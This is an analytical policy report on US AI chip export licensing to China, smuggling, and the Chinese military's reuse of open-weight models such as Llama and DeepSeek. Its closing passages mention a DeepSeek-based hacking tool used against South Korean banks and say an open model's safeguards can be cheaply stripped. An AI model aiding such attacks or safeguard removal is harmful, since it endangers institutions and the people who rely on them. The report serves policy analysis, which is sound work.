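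Private companies' complaints about the military market would be familiar to American contractors. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's publication, cites an anonymous employee of a leading Chinese technology company who complains about the military's tight control of costs and long procurement cycles. The deadlines of three to six months start only when a contract is signed, so a small company could wait a long time for a decision and then have to deliver quickly. Sun thinks the demand for speed also tempts companies to exaggerate what they can do, as 100 Trust did. The PLA may therefore be getting less useful technology than the number of contracts suggests.

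People disagree partly because they expect fusion to achieve different things. In an exchange with Kania on how Washington should respond, Tai Ming Cheung, who studies China's defence industry, insisted that one must first understand what fusion is. His own standard is demanding. As McFaul and colleagues summarise it, fusion should combine civilian and military resources to create something new, not merely put civilian technology to military use. A PLA unit that buys translation software from a private company does not meet that standard.

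Bitzinger, Evron and Yang (2021), in *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, also note that reports in China dwell on how fusion will help the defence industry, the PLA and national goals, while Western analysts worry about a stronger PLA and the transfer of dual-use technology. A partial success could disappoint Beijing and still be a serious problem for Washington. This may be why Kania described fusion as mostly an aspiration in 2021 but told a congressional commission two years later that it was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy (Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*).

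Ordinary purchasing by the PLA is enough to create a problem for export controls. A company can use American chips to build a better translation system and sell it to the PLA, whether or not the sale counts as military-civil fusion.

### Selling to the military and being forced to

Many companies sell to the PLA, but that doesn't mean every company has to. American officials have often treated these as the same claim, although CNAS found no law that requires companies to share their technology with the military.

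The procurement recorded in the award notices looks more like a market than a system of compulsion. The notices name 3,789 bidders, more than half of which won nothing, and companies would have little reason to compete for work that the state was going to force on them anyway. McFaul and colleagues explain why even small contracts are worth competing for. A company that does well can get access to work that the PLA doesn't advertise, often at higher profit margins than civilian sales, and registered military suppliers can also receive government subsidies.

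The PLA's award notices are good evidence that voluntary sales are common, but they don't show how often the state forces companies to hand over models. If officials privately ordered a company to do so, the PLA would not publish an award notice about it.

Companies can also face pressure that falls short of an order. Sun argues that American chip controls have made private companies more dependent on Huawei's chips and on a state that favours companies using them. Military work then gives these companies a visible way to prove their loyalty. A company in that position might seek PLA contracts on its own initiative, and would look like a willing seller in the data.

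Large companies with business abroad have reasons to hold back, since open military work could lose them foreign customers. They have also refused other state requests, as when Tencent and Alibaba initially declined to give the central bank user data for a credit-scoring programme. CNAS doubts that Beijing could produce a complex weapons system by force, even if it can seize a single invention, because such a system needs thousands of suppliers to cooperate. This argument applies less to AI models than to fighter jets, because one company can hand over a finished model in an afternoon.

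An exporter can look up a company's past contracts but not the commands it may receive later. The best available clue may be who runs the company. CNAS cites research on Chinese corporate governance that found political connections on the board or in the chief executive's office were the strongest predictor of whether private companies complied with party orders. That research covered party orders in general, so applying its finding to orders from the army is a guess.

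## AI chips licensed for civilian buyers

Despite this uncertainty about what the Chinese state may demand, American officials have been willing since January 2026 to license powerful AI chips to Chinese companies for civilian use. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 with a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said in its announcement that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

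The rule covers chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

| Condition | What the applicant must provide | Bearing on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Tests of sample chips by an independent laboratory in the United States | Confirms how powerful the chips are |
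| Volume | Figures showing that exports to China stay within half of US shipments of the same chip | Limits the total computing power China can buy |
| Users | Confirmation that the chips are not for a military end use, a military end user or anyone on the Entity List | Excludes military customers the applicant can identify |
| Remote access | The buyer's screening procedures, and a list of intended cloud customers from China and seven other places | Excludes military customers the buyer can identify |
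| Trained models | If the buyer rents out the chips, an assurance that it won't pass models trained on them to undisclosed users | Addresses spillover |

The laboratory tests bring the chips into the United States but do not check who uses them. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, and the United States charges a 25 percent tariff on those that pass through on their way to China.

The rule borrows its definitions of military use from sections 744.21 and 744.22, so it's still unclear how to treat a university with a few navy contracts. The rule doesn't mention the 1260H list, so being on that list doesn't disqualify a buyer.

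Most of the information about users comes from the buyer. A Chinese cloud company tells Nvidia how it screens customers and gives it a list of them, which is only a forecast. Nvidia passes both on to BIS. Apart from keeping the licence, neither company has much reason to doubt a paying customer. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, but its inspectors still need Beijing's permission to visit.

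The condition on trained models is the most ambitious. Taken literally, it would stop Alibaba, which rents out computing power, from publishing an open-weight model it had trained on licensed H200s. The rule doesn't mention publication, and outsiders would struggle to tell which chips had trained a model. A company that kept all its chips for its own researchers would not have to give this assurance.

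BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. This is odd if the aim is to catch military users, because American inspectors should find it easier to visit a building in Malaysia than one in Shenzhen.

### The licensing records

Outsiders could only guess how BIS was applying these conditions until 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records covering December 2025 to May 2026. Such licensing information is normally confidential, but a law lets the committee disclose it. Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). These numbers match the rounded figures in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

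BIS therefore approved about one chip in four, but the share of buyers it approved may differ, because it could approve a buyer for fewer chips than requested. In December 2025 Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent, and BIS approved 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries. The volume condition may also have lowered the number approved, since companies could have exported all 3.44 million chips only after shipping about 6.9 million of the same models to American customers.

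Approving fewer chips limits what Tencent can do overall but does little to separate civilian from military work. A military laboratory renting eight chips from Tencent's cloud would need about one in every 19,000 of the approved chips.

The committee highlighted four buyers, all now on the 1260H list. The chip figures come from Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

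| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals | Joined the 1260H list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% | June 2026 |
| All four | 272,000 | 31% | |

Nearly a third of the chips BIS approved were for companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved its chips. The BIS summary is dated 11 May, and the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD on 8 June. The expanded list has 188 companies, including the carmaker Nio and the robot maker Unitree (Stan (2026), in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*). Alibaba and Baidu strongly reject the military label (Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech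 firms*).

Still, the Pentagon presumably listed the three companies for things they had done before June, and its officials normally help BIS review licence applications. Both decisions are defensible, because the Pentagon has to decide whether a company contributes to China's defence industry, while BIS has to decide whether particular chips are for military use. Tencent could contribute to the defence industry and still use these chips only for civilian work. But much confidence about how the chips are used is harder to defend, because people outside Tencent can see so little of what they are doing.

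The House committee said that every license application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). A rating that is the same for every buyer can't help officials decide which buyers to investigate.

Maginfra, a supplier of computer equipment, might have deserved a higher rating. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, called it and New Matrix, another company named in Nvidia's applications, suspected "smuggling fronts" and "fake companies". The Wire China gives a more mixed picture. Maginfra dates only from February 2025, and its address is in the same office complex as one used by a subsidiary of Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. But it belongs to an asset manager run by the city of Jinan, and it signed a deal worth about $162 million to supply an arm of the China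 Development Bank. None of this proves diversion, but it shows the difficulty of licensing a supplier, whose business is to pass equipment on to others.

The Commerce Department replied that its approach follows the January rule, which it said "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Nvidia said that its shipments were legal and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Neither explained in its reply how anyone verified the buyers' promises. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no need for further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

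### From approval to delivery

The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", so they show what BIS was willing to allow by May 2026, not what reached China. Nvidia had sold no H200s there by late February (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that the quantity shipped was still "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

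Sales then rose quickly. Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason.

Beijing was responsible for much of the delay. It restricted H200 imports to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology, even though they were short of computing power. In August it began to let some in under its own import licences, but companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Washington still presumed against sending chips to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries, so the companies had few places to put them other than Hong Kong, which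 American export law treats as part of China.

Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The storage figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would come to only $4,000 per chip. An H200 costs several times that. Nvidia may not yet have recorded many of the sales, or the estimate may be too high.

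China's government has therefore limited licensed imports at least as much as American screening has. The January rule's conditions have been tested only briefly, and on far fewer chips than BIS approved.

### What the PLA has asked for

Even 10,000 chips is far more than any known PLA request. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick reviewed thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents and described three requests for American computing power in April 2026.

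In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cannot be sold to China without a US licence. It wanted to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models for electromagnetic and infrared modelling, which may mean predicting how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. Two months later another request was for a server with H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". An earlier request, from July 2024, was for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, or about six weeks of work for 10,000 processor cores. The supplier had to be able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s, though some of the work may have been meant for other chips.

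A PLA unit's request for a banned chip is good evidence that the unit wanted the chip and thought a supplier might find one, because a buyer has less reason to ask for something it believes is unobtainable. The request doesn't show that anyone delivered the chip or that the unit would have refused a substitute. The Wire China found tenders for chips that "match Nvidia specifications", which a Chinese product could presumably satisfy.

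Other evidence comes closer to showing use. Reuters found 35 patent filings that link Chinese military research to Nvidia chips. A filing that describes work on a chip suggests the researchers had access to one, but they may have bought it before the ban or rented it. Beihang University's purchase of four A100s is stronger evidence, though the buyer was a civilian university with defence ties, not the PLA.

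The amounts requested are small. McFaul and Bresnick refer to hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but say they cannot assess how much the PLA uses. If there were 300 requests for sixteen chips each, they would total 4,800 chips, or about half a percent of the number that BIS approved in six months. Even if licensing kept 99 percent of the approved chips in civilian hands, nearly 8,800 would reach the military, more than enough to meet all 300 requests.

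A rule has to be almost perfect to keep the PLA from getting the chips it needs for work on this scale. An imperfect rule can still stop the PLA from assembling the tens of thousands of chips that training a leading model may take. The published requests don't show whether the PLA wants to train such a model, and it may have little reason to if it can use the models that Chinese companies train.

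### Nvidia's partners in China

The Wire China compared Nvidia's directory of more than 120 Chinese partners with procurement records and found that at least 23 had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List or linked to the military. The customers included a PLA unit and subsidiaries of three of China's largest defence contractors. The average contract was worth about $250,000.

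These records don't show that each deal included Nvidia products or that the winner delivered anything. Some of the trade could be lawful. CSET estimated in 2023 that at least 27 Nvidia products needed no licence for sale in China, and listed universities can legally buy some foreign-made Nvidia products that are weak enough and contain few controlled parts. One partner, Shandong Yiran, told The Wire China that its military contracts had included no Nvidia products and that its agreement with Nvidia forbids sales to blacklisted customers.

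A supplier's paperwork reveals little about where a reseller's chips end up. SinoInfo, a reseller in Beijing, published a letter from an Nvidia executive authorising it to sell data-centre products, subject to restrictions on end users and end use. Just below the letter, SinoInfo listed its partners, which included two of China's main missile manufacturers. An honest reseller could have both civilian and military partners and keep the two businesses apart. Nvidia would need to see SinoInfo's orders to know whether it did so. Nvidia didn't answer The Wire China's questions about how it vetted SinoInfo.

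Shanghai Pusai, another partner, reported 13 employees in the year it won a contract worth about $12,500 to supply one workstation to a unit of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Export officials are unlikely to notice a sale that small, and even a conscientious reseller might not give it much thought.

### Whether the PLA would rely on American chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has played down the concern that chips licensed for civilian buyers will help China's military. McFaul and Bresnick quote him as saying that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China doesn't need them to build its military. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China has millions of domestic chips.

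The PLA has good reasons to avoid American chips. Washington could cut off supplies or, as Chinese regulators seem to fear, build a weakness into the chips, so a navy would be unwise to design a torpedo around one. Many of the PLA documents that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology. Chinese civilian companies are also moving toward domestic chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to use more of them to run their models, and Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei's. James thinks the H200 came too late, because Chinese chips had already taken over the market. The few thousand chips in the PLA's requests would also put little strain on China's domestic supply, if that supply really is in the millions.

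Yet PLA units have kept requesting American chips, including banned ones. The most likely explanation is that they can use the chips for research without making their weapons depend on them. A laboratory can simulate a torpedo on an American server without putting an American chip in the torpedo. If the supply stops, the laboratory loses time but the weapon still works. The requests that McFaul and Bresnick describe are for this sort of research and simulation. Huang's argument is much more convincing about weapons in service than about the laboratories that design them.

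It also leaves out spillover, which McFaul and Bresnick treat as a separate route. For example, the PLA has adopted models that DeepSeek trained on American-designed chips.

Beijing's behaviour gives Huang some support on substitution. Beijing restricted its internet companies' access to several hundred thousand H200s, apparently because it wanted customers for its own chipmakers. If it had been desperate to free domestic chips for its army, it would probably have welcomed the imports. Its priorities could change in a war or a severe shortage, when military needs would matter more than building up an industry.

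### Smuggling

The licence conditions don't apply to a smuggled chip, because its owner never agreed to screen cloud customers or keep models away from the military.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged smuggling to China before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls.

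Many of the senators' questions concerned Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. Huang said Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips and had found no proof of it. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments and that the Justice Department was also investigating. If Nvidia can't inspect Megaspeed's servers, it will struggle to prove or rule out smuggling.

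A prosecution that became public on 8 December 2025 involved $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. President Trump announced the same day that Nvidia could legally sell H200s to China. In a letter released by Rep. Meeks's office, Democratic lawmakers pointed out that the Justice Department had recently called these chips "integral to modern military applications". Prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker and Nvidia partner, with chip smuggling, according to The Wire China.

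These cases are weaker evidence of military use than they appear. Exporting a restricted chip without a licence is illegal whoever receives it, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the PLA was the customer. Many smuggled chips may well go to commercial AI companies, which want far more of them than the PLA has publicly requested. Huang could be right that the PLA doesn't depend on American chips, even if smugglers bring in thousands of them, but Nvidia can't offer much assurance about who uses chips it has lost track of.

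Supporters of licensing might hope that legal H200 sales would end smuggling, since a company that can buy chips lawfully has little reason to pay a middleman. The first year was a poor test of this, because Beijing kept most of the legal chips out. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). BIS's November rule now restricts the largest of these rental arrangements, which may make smuggled chips more attractive to companies that can't get enough computing power any other way.

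## Military reuse of openly released models

A military that can't get enough chips to train a leading model can download one that someone else trained. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other developers publish the weights of many of their models, and people working for the Chinese and American armed forces have adapted them. This is the clearest form of spillover, because the military doesn't need the developer's chips or consent.

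### ChatBIT

The best-known case is a chatbot called ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and others from universities. The researchers had further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted ChatBIT to process intelligence and answer commanders' questions, and hoped to use it later for planning, simulation training and command decisions.

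ChatBIT did well in the paper's tests, but the tests were not very demanding. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, writes that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on two standard scores. These scores measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer, not whether a commander could rely on it. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not, but ChatBIT had been trained on military material, whereas Vicuna was a general chatbot. Reuters reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, but that figure was an early estimate of Vicuna's general ability, so it isn't evidence that ChatBIT came close to GPT-4.

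The researchers didn't say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters couldn't confirm what it could do. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, notes that the ChatBIT paper called existing language models unsuitable for direct use in intelligence work because they make things up. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that training on 100,000 records could achieve much, since most models learn from trillions of word fragments. That comparison is a little unfair, because adapting a finished model takes far less data than training one from scratch. But the small dataset does mean that nearly all of ChatBIT's ability with language came from Meta's model.

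Adapting a model also takes little computing power. Cheung describes a method popular with Chinese military researchers, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to them. A typical grid of weights in Llama 13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. Multiplying two thin grids, one 5,120 by 8 and the other 8 by 5,120, produces a correction of the same size. The researcher trains only the roughly 82,000 numbers in the thin grids, about 0.3 percent as many as in the original grid.

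Staff of AVIC, China's state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to train aircraft to jam enemy radar. In their simulation, Llama chose the overall jamming settings while a second program, which learned by trial and error, reacted to the opponent's moves. Cheung reports that combining the two raised the second program's score by about 25 to 31 percent. The score came from the researchers' own simulation, so the gain might not carry over to a real aircraft. Researchers under Norinco, a state arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to direct the computer-controlled forces in training exercises.

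### Licences after the download

Meta's licence banned uses including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, the company's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke the acceptable-use policy.

There was little else Meta could do. To enforce the ban, it would have to learn that a military was using Llama, identify the users, and find a court with jurisdiction over them. ChatBIT was unusually easy to detect because its makers published a paper under their own names, but an American company has little prospect of winning a case against a PLA academy in a Chinese court. Even a victory wouldn't retrieve the copies. Meta also couldn't cut off access by closing an account, as the provider of a hosted model can. Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers", and RSIS (2025), a school of international studies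 in Singapore, also points to the difficulty of enforcing them after release.

Meta's ban on military use probably deterred the American military more than the Chinese one, because a large American defence contractor would have more to lose by breaking the licence. In November 2024, days after the Reuters report, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, and it extended similar permission to several allies. That month the American company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 adapted for military planning and intelligence work. Chinese military researchers were also building on Llama models, but without Meta's permission.

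Open weights also give an armed force some independence from its suppliers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) summarises an American national-security memorandum from June 2026. The memorandum lets agencies adapt commercial or open-source systems when ordinary commercial access doesn't suit their mission, and tells them to make sure that no vendor can disable or substantially change a mission system on its own. A company can do either to a model it hosts, but not to a copy of an open-weight model running on the Pentagon's computers. This independence must look more attractive to officials since their dispute with Anthropic over its limits on military use.

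### Object detection in drones

Militaries reused open AI software before Llama existed. In 2015 Joseph Redmon and colleagues released YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a program that finds and labels objects in pictures. Many earlier programs examined parts of a picture separately, but YOLO processed the whole picture in one pass, which made it fast enough for live video. The US Office of Naval Research paid for part of the work.

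YOLO, an openly released object-detection program, can be trained to count cars at a junction or to find armoured vehicles in drone footage. Engineers have adapted it for both kinds of work, and Chinese military researchers have published versions for spotting targets from the air. Joseph Redmon, its original developer, gave up computer vision research in 2020, citing military applications and threats to privacy, but other programmers released an improved version of YOLO within months.

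Detectors like YOLO are small enough to run on a cheap computer aboard a drone, so controls on data-centre chips do little to restrict their use. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed Chinese military tenders and patents and found two dozen for drones that could recognise and track targets or fly together with little human help. It couldn't establish whether anyone had built all the products described.

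### DeepSeek in PLA tenders

By 2025 the PLA had strong Chinese models to choose from. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Haver found the first military procurement document mentioning DeepSeek in February 2025, and more than 150 references by late May, though that count included some documents more than once. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Washington-based Jamestown Foundation, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of notices over six months that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

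These counts probably overlap, so they can't be added. They are also small for a procurement platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, according to Cheung and Lau. But they show that PLA units began asking for a civilian company's model within weeks of its release.

The requests cover a wide range of work. McFaul and Bresnick describe one from August 2025 for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another was for a system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range, a practice network for computer attack and defence, that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A further request was for help with "psychological attack" and propaganda.

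All of these are requests. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that two House committees reviewed similar records and did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Some of what they found had little to do with warfare, including a request for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records.

The PLA's interest has also spread beyond DeepSeek. In May 2026 it asked for comments on a project that would use DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax to write software and build AI agents. All four had to run on an internal military network with no internet connection. That requirement helps explain the appeal of open weights, because using a hosted model would send military data to somebody else's servers. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that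 researchers in a PLA intelligence unit gave this reason for ruling out third-party models for classified material, and instead trained a local model partly on the outputs of an American one.

### Enthusiasm and doubt inside the PLA

Chinese institutions claim to have built military systems with DeepSeek. In February 2025, Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that reportedly used it to carry out support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours.

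Reuters couldn't verify the Xi'an claim, and its figures seem odd. The human planners would have to assess a scenario every 17 seconds for two days. The machine would have about five thousandths of a second per scenario, far too little for a large language model to reason about each one. A conventional simulation may have done most of the assessment.

PLA authors have also raised serious doubts. Cheung and Lau cite experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy who considered R1 too large for small drones and vehicles. The experts preferred V3 for such uses but warned that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The comparison is puzzling because DeepSeek published V3 and R1 at the same size, 671 billion parameters. The experts may have meant one of the company's smaller models.

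Other Chinese defence researchers complained of unpredictable delays, results they couldn't reproduce when the network was under strain, and tests with too few samples to be convincing. Some worried that an enemy could study or manipulate a model whose workings were partly public. The Pentagon can download DeepSeek's weights as easily as the PLA can and look for inputs that make the model fail.

These criticisms make it harder to treat a tender for DeepSeek as a gain in military power, but they are also what one would expect from an organisation that is seriously testing a new tool. An engineer who helped to develop two Chinese fighter jets said in 2025 that a team at AVIC's Shenyang design institute was already using DeepSeek in its research. Such work doesn't require an autonomous weapon, and it can tolerate a model that is sometimes wrong because engineers can check its suggestions.

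### Models of mixed origin

Chinese military developers often combine foreign and domestic models. Haver found patent applications from PLA institutions that named Llama and BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, alongside Chinese models such as Qwen and ChatGLM. ChatGLM comes from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu. DataExa, the contractor that serves both the PLA and China's central bank, said it developed its military model on a platform that included ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM.

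A model's name doesn't always show where it came from. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100 chips to run "DeepSeek-70B". DeepSeek's R1 release included a 70-billion-parameter model that the company had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. If the laboratory meant that model, it wanted to run an American model that a Chinese company had improved.

The military can train an open model on intelligence that no civilian developer can supply. In October 2024, a Norinco institute filed a patent application for a system based on ChatGLM, which it proposed to train on satellite imagery, intercepted signals and reports from human sources. Foreign governments can't withhold China's own intelligence from the institute. Because the institute starts with an open model, it doesn't have to train one in language and general knowledge before adding this material.

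Haver found less evidence of purchases than the patents might suggest. Among hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, Haver identified only three likely and fifteen plausible cases of the PLA or the defence industry buying or seeking it for intelligence purposes. One of the three likely cases was a system to detect early signs of infectious disease.

### From an American chip to a PLA customer

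People who want tighter chip controls often describe a chain in which American chips train a civilian Chinese model, the developer publishes the model, and a contractor turns it into a military product. The best-documented example involves Nvidia, DeepSeek and TRS, a Chinese data company that sells software for analysing public information.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips trained V3 and R1 | DeepSeek's technical reports; Nvidia records cited by a House committee chair | Documented |
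| DeepSeek published R1's weights | The public release in January 2025 | Documented |
| TRS built a strategic simulation model with R1 | A TRS press release from March 2025 | Claimed by TRS |
| PLA institutions received a TRS product based on a DeepSeek model | TRS's annual report for 2024 | Claimed by TRS |
| The PLA received a TRS product based on R1 | None found | Inferred |
| The product made the PLA more capable | None found | Inferred |

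The first link was an ordinary commercial relationship between Nvidia and DeepSeek. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market and could legally sell there until Washington tightened its rules in October 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes records in which Nvidia credited R1's performance on those chips to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware". The House Select Committee on China, whose chair cited the records, also says that DeepSeek runs on chips that Nvidia could not legally sell to China. If so, part of this link violated export controls as well as being a source of spillover.

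DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which doesn't ban military use, so TRS didn't need DeepSeek's permission or help. American companies use Chinese models in the same way. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it ran customised Qwen models for customer support on servers in the United States and had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer.

TRS's claims connect DeepSeek to the PLA and R1 to a product with military uses, but they don't show that the PLA received R1 through TRS. Haver reports that TRS named the PLA's National Defense University and National University of Defense Technology among the customers for its intelligence model. According to its annual report, TRS adopted a DeepSeek model as the foundation for its products in April 2024, eight months before DeepSeek released V3. TRS later added R1 and advertised the resulting model for wartime simulations and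 crisis prediction, but didn't name a military buyer for it. TRS also has a commercial reason to exaggerate.

McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing the commercial companies that build China's most capable models will eventually slow the PLA, because the PLA is adopting those companies' models. They are probably right about the direction of the effect, but its size is uncertain, because DeepSeek might have trained a similar model a little later on other chips, and the PLA might have been satisfied with a weaker one.

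An end-use rule limiting the H800s to civilian work would not have kept R1 from the PLA, because DeepSeek could have followed the rule and still released the model openly. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services. If true, this matters for sanctions on the company, but the PLA could have downloaded R1 without DeepSeek's consent or help.

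Direct contact with Zhipu might give the PLA more than it can download, such as technical help or unreleased models. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the two, and did not say what the visitors discussed. The visits are also consistent with an ordinary sales pitch.

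### Whether withholding weights still helps

Developers who withhold a powerful model hope to delay its misuse and give others time to prepare. The length of the delay depends on what substitutes people can get. In Commey's mathematical model, each group finds an adequate substitute for the withheld model after a random wait. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of *λ* per year, its average wait is 1/*λ* years. The chance that it still has none after *t* years, and so would gain something it lacks if the model were released then, is e^(−*λt*).

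| Group | Assumed rate | Average wait | Chance of having no substitute after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders, such as people who secure software | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers with few resources | Near 0 | Very long | Nearly 100% |

At these rates, withholding is more likely to leave a defender without a substitute than it is to leave a hostile state without one. But Commey chose the rates for illustration, and other choices reverse the result. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, the chance of still having none after a year is 82 percent for adversaries and 22 percent for defenders, so withholding mainly affects the adversaries.

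Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding another model then does not reduce that state's capability and may deprive defenders of a useful tool, though withholding it can still be worthwhile if it stops enough small-time attackers. The PLA probably already has adequate substitutes for translation, document analysis and ordinary programming. If Meta had never released Llama, the makers of ChatBIT might have had to use a weaker base in 2023 or 2024. By late 2026 they could choose among several strong Chinese models. Moonshot had just released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls the largest open model in the world.

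Withholding the most advanced models can still gain time. Commey cites the British government's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A later case fits this estimate. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that in September an American developer judged Zhipu's newest open model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Being on the Entity List didn't stop Zhipu from building the model or releasing it openly.

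A five-month delay is long enough to fix a lot of vulnerable software if the people responsible for it have access to the withheld model and act quickly. It does much less to hinder a PLA project that will run for years. The delay is also hard to attribute to withholding the weights alone. Zhipu needed time to train its model anyway, and American officials accuse Chinese developers of copying capabilities from hosted American models, which withholding the weights doesn't prevent.

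Opportunistic attackers are a separate problem. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the House committee say the attacker used an open Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A small group might not have been able to carry out the attack without that model, though a state agency might have. An open model's safeguards can deter a casual user, but the committee says a determined user can remove them from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars.

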